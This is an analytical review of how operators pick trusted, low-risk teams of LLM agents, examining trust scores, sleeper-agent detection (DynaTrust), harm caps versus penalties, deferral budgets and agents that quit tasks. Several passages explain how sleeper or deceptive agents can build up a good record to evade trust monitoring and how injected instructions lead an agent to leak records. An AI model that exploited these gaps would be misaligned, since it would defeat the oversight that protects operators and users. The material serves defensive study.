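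The exposure cap can keep a vulnerable agent out even when the reward is large enough to outweigh a penalty. This difference matters when deciding how much task score to give up. In Jamshidi's results, the representative high-performance team had six agents, a fitness of 2.77 (average 1.70) and a risk score of 0.42 (average 0.30).

### Searching for the team

Twenty agents can form about a million sets, of which 859,320 meet the role rules. SGTO-MAS searches them with a population of 20 candidate teams, which it improves over up to 30 rounds. Each candidate is a row of 20 numbers, one per agent, and a positive number means the agent is on the team. In each round, a candidate moves either towards another candidate picked at random (exploration) or towards the best one found so far (exploitation). A repair step then fills any missing roles and drops agents until the team fits the limits. If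 the search stalls or the candidates become too similar, the program can replace or alter some of them.

The request's risk changes the size of these moves:

- exploitation step = β₀ × (1 − Ω)
- exploration step = r₀ × (1 + Ω)

According to the paper, high-risk requests make the search more conservative and favour small improvements to trusted teams. The formulas only partly match this description, because the steps towards the best team shrink as the risk rises but the random steps grow. Suppose an agent has the number −0.4 in one candidate and 1.0 in the best team, and β₀ is 0.5. With Ω at 0, the candidate moves half the distance, to 0.3, and the agent joins the team. With Ω at 0.8, it moves a tenth of the distance, to −0.26, and the agent stays out. The search therefore settles more slowly on the best team it has found when a request is dangerous. Swapping the two signs would make the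 formulas match the paper's description.

The operator does not need a swarm for a pool of this size. Nearly all the teams in the experiment had four agents, and only 1,200 teams of four meet the role rules. The swarm rates up to about 600 candidates per request and may still miss the best one. A simple loop could rate all 1,200 and would always find the best team of four. This would take little compute, because the agents do not run until the search is over. A swarm makes more sense with 100 agents, which can form over a billion teams of six.

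*Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) replaces the search with many small choices. Each agent scores the others by trust, stated confidence, disagreement with its own answer, fit between their roles, and the tokens needed to read their message. It then reads messages only from the few agents with the highest scores. This is simpler, but it cannot account for how a team's members work together.

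### Combining the answers

The selected agents respond separately, and SGTO-MAS measures how similar their answers are in meaning. Each answer's score rises with trust in the agent, agreement with the other answers and estimated quality, and falls with the risk detected in the answer. SGTO-MAS then returns the highest-scoring answer or merges several of the best.

Suppose the weights are 0.3 for trust, 0.3 for agreement, 0.2 for quality and 0.2 for risk, and every answer has a quality of 0.5. The more trusted agent from the earlier example has read the supplier's page and proposes sending the finance department's records to an outside address. It has a trust score of 0.8, an agreement with the others of 0.4 and a detected risk of 0.6, so its total is 0.24 + 0.12 + 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.34. The less trusted agent has a trust score of 0.6, an agreement of 0.8 and a detected risk of 0.1. Its total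 is higher, at 0.18 + 0.24 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.50, so the system selects its answer.

The agreement term helps here because only one agent has gone wrong. If three of four agents had read the same page and followed the same instruction, agreement would favour them.

### How slowly trust falls

After each request, SGTO-MAS updates the trust score of every agent that took part:

new trust = λ × old trust + (1 − λ) × (S − R)

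S is a score for compliance with rules such as respecting tool limits. R is a penalty for hallucination, unsafe tool use, data leaks and susceptibility to malicious instructions. The smoothing factor λ sets how much of the old trust score carries over, and trust stays between 0 and 1.

If λ = 0.9 and an agent with a trust score of 0.8 fails badly, with a compliance score of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.5, its new trust score is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.69. If it keeps failing in the same way, its trust falls as follows.

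| Failures in a row | Trust score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.42 |

After three failures the unrounded score is 0.502, so a selector that excludes agents below 0.5 would exclude this one only after a fourth failure. The penalty would have to be 7.4 for a single leak to reduce trust to zero.

Smoothing also reduces the record to a weighted mean. If an agent normally earns 0.8 per task but fails badly on one task in ten, earning −0.3, its trust will settle around 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 0.69. A harmless agent that earns 0.69 on every task ends up with the same trust.

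Slow change also has advantages. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) updates reputation with a similar moving average, and presents the fading of old results as a benefit because agents can recover from past errors. In the example, an agent that returns to earning 0.8 takes seven tasks to regain just over half of the trust it lost. False alarms from a detector therefore do little lasting damage to a good agent.

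Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence on this trade-off in *DynaTrust*, a study of "sleeper agents", which behave well until triggered. They planted sleepers among the programmer agents in four multi-agent frameworks, each running on five different models, and mixed ordinary programming tasks with attacks at a ratio of five to one. DynaTrust lowers an agent's trust score gradually and replaces the agent once the score falls below 0.3. The alternative removed an agent as soon as it failed a check.

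| Response | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | n/a |
| Immediate removal | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| Gradual trust (DynaTrust) | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Immediate removal blocked 2.4 percentage points more attacks but completed 18.4 points fewer tasks. DynaTrust can adjust trust gradually because it does not rely on trust alone. A small model screens every instruction that one agent sends to another, and a jury of trusted agents votes on the doubtful ones. In the detailed results, this checking blocked about 80% of attacks without any trust history, so the history added roughly 12 points. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, trust in the sleeper dropped at turns 7 and 34, but DynaTrust did not remove it until turn 69. In a system without the checks, the sleeper could have done harm until then.

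DynaTrust makes trust fall faster than it rises. It keeps a count g of good evidence and a count b of bad evidence, multiplies each failure by a penalty factor before adding it to b, and calculates trust as g / (g + b). With invented counts of g = 18 and b = 2, trust is 0.90. If the penalty factor is 10, one failure lowers it to 18/30 = 0.60, and the agent needs 90 good interactions to return to 0.90. A failure has less effect on an agent with a long good record. With counts of 198 and 2, the same failure lowers trust only from 0.99 to 0.94, so a sleeper agent can protect itself by behaving well for a long time first. The moving average in SGTO-MAS does not have this weakness, because old successes soon have little effect on it.

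Another option is to increase the penalty with each offence. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) compares three penalties for agents that submit false reports. If a false report lowers an agent's reputation as much as a valid one raises it, the agent can offset false reports with valid ones indefinitely. A larger fixed penalty still lets its reputation settle at a stable level. With an escalating penalty, its reputation has to decay if it keeps submitting false reports, because the number of valid reports needed to offset them grows with the square of the number of false ones.

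No update rule can respond to failures that nobody detects. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) analyses a moving average of this kind in a theoretical model of a sender who may misreport bad news. An honest report of bad news raises the sender's score, a detected lie lowers it, and an undetected lie leaves it unchanged. If a sender is honest a fraction h of the time and the receiver detects a fraction d of the lies, the score settles around h / (h + d(1 − h)). A sender that lies half the time, with 20% of its lies detected, would score 0.83 instead of the 0.50 it would get if every lie were detected. SGTO-MAS could overstate trust even more, because it would count an undetected violation as compliance.

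Trust based on past behavior also cannot predict an agent's first betrayal. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines an agent's record with a check of its current answer. It compares the answer with the other agents' answers, has a small language model judge its content, and limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. In tests with ten agents, three of them malicious, it answered 62.0% of competition mathematics problems correctly, compared with 54.4% for the best of seven other methods. Its lead was almost as large without an attack (66.8% against 59.3%), so much of the benefit probably comes from catching ordinary mistakes. On programming tasks, it was only 0.2 points ahead under attack and 1.8 points behind without one.

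SGTO-MAS separately discounts trust in new agents by multiplying it by 1 − e^(−n/c), where n is the number of interactions and c is a constant. With c = 10, a trust score of 0.8 counts as 0.31 after 5 interactions and 0.76 after 30. This avoids the problem with credibility scoring, where a new agent and a well-tested one can have the same score. An agent with no history counts as zero, so it still needs some supervised work first.

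### Averaged and summed risk

SGTO-MAS calculates a team's risk differently for different threats. It adds the agents' probabilities of misusing a tool, but it averages their probabilities of leaking data or obeying a planted instruction. An average can fall even when the team becomes more dangerous. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that the agents leak independently.

| Team | Average leakage risk | Summed leakage risk | Chance of at least one leak |
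|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents at 10% each | 10% | 20% | 19.0% |
| The same two and a third at 1% | 7% | 21% | 19.8% |

The third agent removes no risk, since the other two still have the data and can leak it. A selector that minimises the average risk would still add it, and could keep adding safe agents to bring the average down. The sum of the agents' risks never falls when an agent is added, and by the union bound the true chance of a leak can never exceed that sum.

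In SGTO-MAS all the selected agents receive the request, so an operator should add up their leakage risks instead of averaging them. An average would be correct if the system gave the data to only one randomly chosen member of the team. The penalty on team size partly offsets the dilution caused by averaging, but only if its weight is large enough.

### Results on 500 requests

Jamshidi tested SGTO-MAS with a pool of 20 agents: ten reasoners, four verifiers, three tool agents and three planners. The agents ran on four models, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-R1 and two sizes of Llama 3. Half of the 500 requests were benign, and the other half contained attacks or other threats. Jamshidi compared SGTO-MAS with alternatives including random selection, all 20 agents at once, a debate among agents, and teams modelled on the AutoGen and Camel frameworks.

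| Method | Accuracy | Risk score | Agreement | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGTO-MAS | 0.842 | 0.301 | 0.876 | 24.1 |
| All 20 agents | 0.840 | 0.389 | 0.980 | 36.2 |
| Debate | 0.803 | 0.372 | 0.951 | 29.1 |
| Camel style | 0.798 | 0.385 | 0.945 | 28.1 |
| AutoGen style | 0.781 | 0.412 | 0.932 | 27.5 |
| Random selection | 0.745 | 0.498 | 0.881 | 22.8 |

The saving in time is the most convincing result. SGTO-MAS took a third less time than using all 20 agents together and was about as accurate. If accuracy is the share of the 500 requests answered correctly, the two differ by one request (421 against 420). Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, since the most accurate method had the lowest agreement.

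The lead of almost 10 points over random selection suggests that the choice of agents matters, but the role rules may explain part of it. A randomly chosen team could lack a verifier, for example, and Jamshidi does not report a comparison with random teams that met the same rules.

Using all the agents scored slightly higher than SGTO-MAS (0.532 against 0.528) on SGTO-MAS's own measure, which combines trust, agreement, quality and risk. A fixed selection rule scored 0.510 and random selection 0.425. The gap between SGTO-MAS and using all the agents is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, about 0.017. The advantage of SGTO-MAS over using all the agents therefore depends on the time it saves and on whether its lower risk score means less harm.

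### What the risk score measures

The risk scores come from the threat categories assigned to the requests and the formulas for each agent's vulnerability, not from counts of agents that obeyed a planted instruction or leaked a record. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, warns against inferring risk from the name of an attack. It recommends naming the property that needs protection and verifying that the harm occurred.

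Several reported figures also suggest that the risk score barely reflects actual attacks. Across the 500 requests, it averaged 0.300 with a standard deviation of 0.0215. With equal numbers of benign and adversarial requests, the two groups' average scores can differ by at most twice the standard deviation, or 0.043. Either the selector removed almost all the added danger from the attacks, or the score hardly changed in response to them. The result for data leakage attacks has the same mean and standard deviation, so it is the overall risk score reported again.

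The comparison with random selection is just as puzzling, because random selection has a higher risk (0.498) than the full pool (0.389). If risk is an average over the team, the two should be equal on average, and if it is a sum, random teams should have less. The reported score may include something else, such as credit for verifiers that stop an attack, but then the role rules could again account for much of the advantage.

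### Signs that trust and team size barely changed

Jamshidi reports a correlation of 0.982 between trust and the internal score, and concludes that trust is a central guiding signal. But the score includes trust as one of its terms, so the two would rise together even if trust were unrelated to answer quality. Quality and confidence both stayed at 0.5 in every run, so the quality term could not add independent information.

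Trust scores hardly varied. They averaged 0.406 with a minimum of 0.400, so at most 29 of the 500 runs can have had a score of 0.5 or more. A few unusual runs may therefore account for most of the correlation. The published algorithm may explain the lack of variation, because it resets the trust scores to their starting values at the beginning of each request and updates them at the end. If the program followed the algorithm literally, it discarded each update before the next request could use it, and the experiment did not test learning from past behavior.

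The size of the team hardly varied either, although half of the requests were adversarial. Every team had at least four members, and the 500 runs produced 2,021 agent outputs, 21 more than teams of exactly four would have produced. At least 479 teams therefore had exactly four members. The selector may still have changed which agents it used.

The breakdown by role contains errors. Its maximums are two reasoners, one verifier, one tool agent and one planner, which add up to five, but the largest team had six agents. It also gives the number of planners as 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, but a number that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half has a standard deviation of 0.5. These errors do not directly affect the main comparison, but they are a reason to repeat the experiment before relying on its finer details.

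### Disturbing the system and removing its parts

Jamshidi also tested how SGTO-MAS copes when something goes wrong.

| Disturbance | Change in internal score | Change in fitness | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing agents | −2.5% | −5.1% | +8% |
| Random errors in trust | −3.0% | −6.8% | +12% |
| Inflated risk estimates | +3.2% | −3.3% | +20% |
| Disrupted consensus | −5.3% | −8.6% | +15% |

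Disrupting consensus lowered the internal score the most, which suggests that the step that combines the answers needs at least as much protection as the choice of agents. Inflating the risk estimates raised the score, which is harder to explain because the formula for an answer's score subtracts risk. Attacks lowered the internal score only slightly, by 0.012 for spreading hallucinations and 0.020 for tool misuse. These small drops do not show that few attacks succeeded, since an answer could follow a planted instruction and lose little of its score.

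In another test, Jamshidi removed parts of the method one at a time. Without risk modelling, the internal score rose from 0.528 to 0.540 and the risk score from 0.30 to 0.42. This doesn't show that risk modelling reduces harm, although it resembles the trade-off an operator would expect, a little performance for a large reduction in risk. A selector that penalises a certain risk score will choose teams that do well on that score, whether or not they cause less harm. The same problem applies to the trust model, because removing it lowered a score that includes trust.

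Removing trust weighting from the consensus reduced fitness the most, by 10.4%. But if the agents in a team all have trust scores of about 0.4, weighting by trust gives nearly the same result as a plain average. A drop that large is plausible only if trust varied considerably within teams, and the reported averages give little sign of that.

### How Jamshidi describes the limits

Jamshidi anticipates some of these objections. The paper describes the fixed quality and confidence values as neutral placeholders, does not use them as evidence of robustness, and proposes replacing them with calibrated estimates and external correctness labels. The discussion also states that the correlations do not establish causes, that the models, prompts and threats were fixed, that a person has to set the weights in advance, and that consensus is a weak point. The paper therefore claims only that the method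 is feasible as a prototype.

Jamshidi also assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the trust scores or the search itself. Real attackers may try to, so the estimates need their own protection.

These replies are fair for a proposal, but better confidence estimates would not show whether the selected teams cause less harm, which is the main question. To test this, an operator could compare SGTO-MAS with random teams of the same size that meet the same role rules. Both should face the same attacks, with trust carried over between requests. The operator should use the logs to count leaks and cases where agents obeyed attackers' instructions, independently of the selector's scores. If the harm rates are equal, any reduction in harm comes from the role rules and the smaller team, and the operator can keep those and drop the rest.

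## Setting how much task score to give up

The team with the lowest harm rate often doesn't have the highest task score, so an operator has to decide how much score to give up for safety. A selector can apply that decision as a cap or a penalty. With a cap, the operator sets the highest acceptable harm rate, and the selector picks the highest-scoring team within it. With a penalty, the selector reduces each team's score in proportion to its harm rate and picks the team with the highest result.

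### Capping harm or penalising it

Four teams with invented figures show how the two methods differ.

| Team | Task score | Harm rate | Score after penalty, w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 4% | **0.860** | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| W | 0.87 | 2.6% | 0.844 | 0.74 | 0.09 |
| Y | 0.86 | 1% | 0.850 | **0.81** | 0.56 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.698 | 0.69 | **0.64** |

A cap of 5% selects X, 3% selects W, 2% selects Y and 0.5% selects Z. A cap of 0.1% rules out all four.

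The penalty version uses

value = task score − w × harm rate

If the task score is the share of tasks completed, the weight w is the number of completed tasks that one harmful run cancels out. X and Y have the same value when 0.90 − 0.04w = 0.86 − 0.01w, which gives w = 0.04 / 0.03 = 1.33. Y and Z have the same value when w = 0.16 / 0.008 = 20. Weights below 1.33 therefore select X, weights between 1.33 and 20 select Y, and weights above 20 select Z.

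W is never the best choice, whatever the weight. It beats Y only at weights below 0.625 and X only at weights above 2.14. Moving from Y to W gains 1 point of score and adds 1.6 points of harm, while moving from W to X gains 3 points of score and adds only 1.4 points of harm. An operator who accepts the first move should therefore also accept the second.

A selector with a 3% cap can score higher than W by sending a random two-thirds of tasks to X and the rest to Y. The average harm rate is then exactly 3% and the average score is 0.887. This is acceptable only if the cap applies to the average over all tasks. If it applies to each task, the selector cannot use X, and W is the best choice.

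A cap suits harms that a law or contract already limits. It doesn't require anyone to decide how many completed tasks a leaked record is worth, and it lets the selector reject every team. But a cap doesn't account for differences in harm between teams that meet it. With a 3% cap, the selector picks W over Y because W scores one point higher, even though W causes 2.6 times as much harm.

Teams whose harm rate is close to the cap also need many runs to show that they are under it. If W caused harm in 26 of 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate is about 3.6%. A selector that applies the 3% cap to upper bounds would reject W and choose Y, which caused harm in 10 of 1,000 runs and has an upper bound of 1.7%.

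A penalty counts every harmful run, including those of teams far below any cap, but a high enough score can make up for more harm. At a weight of 5, a team with a perfect score and a harm rate of 3.5% has a value of 0.825, which is higher than Y's. An operator can guard against this by capping the harms that no score should offset and penalising whatever harm remains. With a 3% cap and a weight of 5, the selector rules out X and the perfect-scoring team, then ranks Y above W.

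### Who should set the number

The weight w can sometimes be calculated from dollar values. If a completed task is worth $5 and a harmful run costs $50, w is 10 and the selector picks Y. When the harm has no obvious price, as with a leaked medical record, people may find it easier to agree on a cap than on a weight.

In both cases the number is a judgement about whose losses matter and how much. Those who bear the harm or answer for it, such as the customer or a regulator, should set it, not the developer of the selector. They should do so before they see the teams' results, or they may be tempted to put the cap just above the harm rate of the team they prefer.

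*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) starts from a number of this kind. Its main example is a hospital that runs its own medical model. The hospital's contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail an automatic check of dosages, contraindications and guideline citations. The hospital cannot meet this limit by averaging its results with other hospitals', and a cluster of early failures would already breach it.

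### When caution costs score

Avoiding risky agents doesn't lower the task score when the agents that cause harm also do the task badly. The loss seemed small for SGTO-MAS, which gave up 0.012 of its internal score for a risk score 0.12 lower. The loss is larger when a risky agent finds good answers that its teammates miss, and it then depends on how the team combines several answers into one.

Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe this with a model they call the selection bottleneck. Every agent answers the same question, and a judge picks one answer. The expected quality of that answer is

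Q = s × O + (1 − s) × M

where O is the expected quality of the best answer, M is the average quality of all the answers, and s is the judge's ability to pick. A judge that picks at random has an s of 0, and one that always finds the best answer has an s of 1.

For any single team the formula is true by definition, because Maryanskyy and colleagues define s as the share of the gap between M and O that the judge closes. Applying it to a changed team assumes that s stays the same, which may not be true if a new agent's wrong answers are unusually convincing or unusually easy to rule out.

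A mixed team is better than copies of its best member only if the judge is good enough. Let μ be the average quality of the best member's answers, and assume that its copies all give much the same answer, so that a judge gains nothing by choosing among them. The mixed team wins when Q is greater than μ, which means

s > (μ − M) / (O − M)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three agents have an average quality of 0.80, the strongest averages 0.85 alone, and the best of their three answers has an expected quality of 0.90. To do better than the strongest agent does alone, the judge needs an s above (0.85 − 0.80) / (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.5.

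The same reasoning shows when a weaker agent helps. Adding one raises the best answer by some amount G, because it will occasionally succeed where the others fail. It also lowers the average by some amount D. Quality changes by s × G − (1 − s) × D, so the new agent helps when

s > D / (G + D)

When an agent joins a team of n agents, D is the team's average quality minus the new agent's, divided by n + 1. If a fourth agent with an average quality of 0.60 joins the three above, whose average is 0.80, D is (0.80 − 0.60) / 4 = 0.05. If the new agent raises the best answer from 0.90 to 0.92, G is 0.02, and the judge's s must be above 0.05 / 0.07, or about 0.71.

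| Judge's ability s | Three agents | With the weaker fourth agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.835 |
| 0.9 | 0.890 | 0.903 |

Reading the table from right to left shows how the team's score changes when the fourth agent is excluded because it is risky. The score falls by 1.3 points with the better judge but rises by 1.5 points with the poorer one.

The formula covers only quality, but a new agent may also add harm. At a penalty weight of 10, a gain of 1.3 points is worth having only if the agent raises the team's harm rate by less than 0.13 percentage points.

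Maryanskyy and colleagues tested five versions of a three-agent team on 42 tasks, including coding, summaries and policy questions. A panel of three models compared each team's final answer with the answer from a single call to Claude Opus. A win rate of 0.5 means the two did equally well. For three versions, the same panel had also chosen the team's final answer, which could bias the comparison in the team's favour, so they repeated it with independent judges.

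| Agents | How the team produced one answer | Win rate | Win rate with independent judges | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Haiku | Judges picked one | 0.929 | 0.726 | 1.0 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges picked one | 0.810 | 0.611 | 2.5 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges picked one | 0.512 | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The agents voted | 0.496 | 0.506 | 1.9 |
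| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model merged the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 | 1.9 |

Picking one answer worked far better than merging several, which fits the earlier finding that teams weaken their expert's contribution by compromising. The independent judges gave nearly the same ranking, but the lead over a single call shrank by about half for the team with Haiku and by almost two-thirds for the team with GPT-5.4. There were effectively only two independent judges, because the third rated 99.6% of its comparisons as ties.

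The team with Haiku, a much weaker and cheaper model, did best, which is the most surprising result. It does not test the formula for adding an agent, because Haiku replaced GPT-5.4 instead of joining it. Removing GPT-5.4 may have helped by itself, and the experiment had no team of only Opus and Gemini to check this. Maryanskyy and colleagues had not planned the comparison and call it exploratory. They also did not measure harm, so the result shows only that a weaker agent need not lower quality when a capable judge picks the answer.

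### Applying a new risk requirement to existing agents

A risk requirement can change after the agents are trained, for example when a customer adds a rule. In *TRAM*, Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2026) meet new requirements by recombining existing policies, the learned rules by which agents choose their actions. They first state the problem as maximizing expected reward with a cap on risk. Solving this from scratch for every new requirement can be too slow, so they replace the cap with a penalty on risk.

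At each step, TRAM considers every available action under every policy and calculates

score = expected reward − c × risk of the policy

where c is the penalty weight. The expected reward is what the agent would collect by taking the action and then following that policy. TRAM takes the action with the highest score and repeats the calculation at the next step, so one run can switch between policies several times.

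The operator can also exclude every policy whose own risk exceeds a cap, but the combination may still exceed it. For example, two policies might each spend 4% of their time in a forbidden area, one near the start of its route and the other near the end. A run that switches from the first to the second halfway could spend 8% of its time there, although both policies meet a 5% cap.

Most of the tests used simulated robots. When Chehade and colleagues added a danger zone to a robot-arm task after training, TRAM cut the failure rate from 85% to 26%. In a navigation task, it cut the probability of hitting a new barrier from 50.2% to 20.9%.

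A very high penalty can keep an agent from completing its task. In a separate navigation test with c set to a million, TRAM hit the barrier in only 8.6% of runs but reached its goal in only 10%. A controller that trained on the new task for about 40 minutes reached the goal in 99.7% of runs but hit the barrier in 24%, even though its training included a 10% limit. An operator therefore needs to measure the finished system's harm rate even if its training included a limit.

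The language-model test used two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B and Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B, and TRAM chose which one generated each token. TRAM used a reward model to estimate answer quality and penalized either model for departing from the behavior of a safe reference model. The combination scored highest on the reward model without the penalty, but GPT-4 rated TRAM's answers better overall in pairwise comparisons.

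Chehade and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, in which a system that maximises an imperfect measure of quality ends up exploiting the measure's errors. Penalising risk therefore lowered the measured score without lowering quality as judged by GPT-4. An operator who sees a selector's score fall after adding a penalty should check with a second measure whether the work has become worse. The test provides weaker evidence about safety, because its risk term measured distance from a reference model rather than counting harmful outcomes.

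### Deferral as a further choice

An operator can also compare the teams with deferring to a person. Suppose a person would score 0.95 on the tasks above without causing harm, and the operator values the person's time at 0.35 of a completed task. Deferral is then worth 0.60. Z is worth more than deferral at any penalty weight below 50, so only an operator with a higher weight should defer everything. If Z were not in the pool, deferral would beat Y at a weight of 26 or more.

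Deferring only the doubtful cases usually means giving up less. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule for doing this when several agents debate a multiple-choice question. After each round, the system acts on the leading answer, continues the debate or, after the fourth round, passes the question to a person.

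The operator first sets an error budget β, the highest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. The method divides it into three parts:

β = δ + α + ε

- δ covers the chance that the estimates of reliability are too high because of bad luck in the past cases.
- α is the error the system will tolerate when it acts, so it needs a reliability of at least 1 − α.
- ε covers information lost because the system reduces a whole debate to two numbers, the average probability the agents give the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up.

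The system estimates reliability by finding the past debates whose two numbers were most similar at the same round and counting how often the leading answer was right. It then makes two deductions from that rate, one because the past debates are only similar to the current one, and one for sampling error. In the experiments, the deduction for sampling error with k past debates was √(5.99 / (2k)), which is 7.6 percentage points for 512 debates.

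For example, suppose β is 20%, and δ is 3% and ε is 2%, as in the experiments. That leaves 15% for α, so the system needs 85% reliability to act. If the leading answer was right in 97% of 512 similar debates and the deduction for dissimilarity is 2 points, the estimate is 97 − 2 − 7.6 = 87.4%, and the system acts. If the leading answer was right in only 94% of them, the estimate is 84.4%, and the debate continues.

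Wang and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong action stays within β if the past cases resemble the new ones and the allowances for dissimilarity and lost information are large enough. Their checks can reveal that an allowance is too small, but can't prove that it is large enough. The budget β limits wrong actions as a share of all cases, including deferred ones, so a system that acts on 10% of cases and is wrong in half of them has an error rate of only 5%.

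In the experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated questions from six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Error rate if it always answered after round four | Budget β | Cases acted on | Errors among those | Wrong actions, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| ARC | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 6.1% | 4.4% |
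| GPQA | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 17.5% | 9.4% |
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| MuSR | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 29.7% | 2.7% |

The system made fewer errors when it acted than it would have made by answering everything, and on the first four benchmarks it still handled more than half the cases. The paper stresses that it used only 9% to 12% of its budget on the benchmarks with enough data. But every budget in the table is larger than the error rate in the column before it, so a system that answered every question after the fourth round would also have stayed within budget.

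The budgets are so large because Wang and colleagues derived them from the data. They set β as a multiple of each benchmark's error rate, and chose the multiple that let the system act most often on training data while using no more than a tenth of the budget. They describe the budgets for GPQA and MuSR as signs of insufficient data, not as settings for real use. An operator whose contract sets the budget cannot enlarge it this way.

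This version of the method cannot support small budgets. Even if the leading answer were right in all 512 similar debates, the deduction for sampling error would leave an estimate of 92.4%, so α must be at least 7.6% and β at least 12.6%. Lowering the deduction to 2 points would take about 7,500 similar debates.

A simple threshold on the agents' average confidence did about as well as Wang and colleagues' method. When they tuned the threshold to act on the same share of cases, its accuracy was within half a point of their method's on the four benchmarks they compared. A tuned classifier was 1.6 points more accurate on LogiQA. Their method is therefore useful because it turns a budget into a rule before deployment, not because it picks better cases. An operator with a few hundred labelled cases could instead tune a threshold and check the error rate on fresh ones.

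### What a tighter limit costs

Khosravi and Huo show more directly what is lost by deferring cases, although they studied single models, not teams. Their method limits the error rate among released answers, so deferring more cases does not dilute it. The method also has to work while the model keeps learning from new cases.

The model writes five answers to each question, and its confidence is the share that agree. The method tests 15 confidence thresholds at once. Each threshold has a running figure that starts at 1 and changes whenever an answer's confidence passes that threshold. With a 20% limit and the largest step the method allows, a correct answer multiplies the figure by 1.125 and a wrong one by 0.5.

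The method approves a threshold when its figure reaches 150, which takes 43 correct answers in a row at this step size. If the true error rate at a threshold were exactly 20%, the figure would stay the same on average, since 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1. If the error rate is 20% or more, the probability that the figure ever reaches 150 is at most 1 in 150. With 15 thresholds, the chance of ever approving an unsafe one is therefore at most 10%. The system uses the most permissive threshold it has approved and withholds every answer below it.

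When the model answered every question in MedQA, a set written in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it got 31.5% wrong. The limit determined how many answers the system could release.

| Limit on errors among released answers | Answers released | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or 10% | None | n/a |
| 15% | 29.4% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| 25% | 63.9% | 19.0% |
| 30% | 82.1% | 25.7% |

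Out of 1,000 questions, a 30% limit releases 821 answers, about 211 of them wrong. A 15% limit releases 294, about 34 of them wrong. The tighter limit therefore avoids about 177 errors but withholds about 350 correct answers, or about two for each error avoided. If a withheld answer is worth nothing, the tighter limit is better only for an operator who considers an error at least twice as bad as a correct answer is good. If a person can answer the withheld questions well and cheaply, the tighter limit is worth choosing even for an operator who considers errors somewhat less bad than that.

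How much task score an operator must give up depends mainly on how good the model is. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with an overall error rate of 5% could release 71.7% of its answers under a 5% limit. On MedQA, no threshold met even a 10% limit, so an operator with the hospital's 5% contract would have to find a better model or leave every question to a person.

Deployed systems may also withhold more than the system did in these tests. The tests showed each question 30 times in shuffled order, which gave the method far more evidence than 1,018 different questions would. When Khosravi and Huo arranged the questions in deliberately difficult orders, the system released nothing in 9 of 16 tests.

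The proven limit includes a statistical allowance that shrinks as the system releases more answers. In a live test with a 40% limit, the running error rate reached 57.7% in at least one repetition. This is not a violation under the paper's definition, but it probably would be under a contract like the hospital's, where an early cluster of failures is a breach.

### Agents that may quit

The agent itself can also decide when to defer. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, using single agents running on 12 models. The 144 scenarios came from ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The users' requests were harmless but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, and the agent could let in the wrong person if it doesn't ask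 for more details.

Each agent worked with three prompts. The baseline did not mention quitting, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the strictest required it to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information. Another model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average, while the strict instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. That 0.03 is an average over two groups of models that responded very differently. Across the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by 0.10. The open models mostly did not follow the instruction, and their safety rose by only 0.15.

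| Model | Tasks quit under the strict instruction | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.2% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 11.8% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.6% | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three-quarters of its tasks and lost hardly any helpfulness, while GPT-4o lost about a quarter of its helpfulness score. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. This is plausible in their experiment, because most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness without the option to quit, and the researchers used a setting that steers the simulation towards failure.

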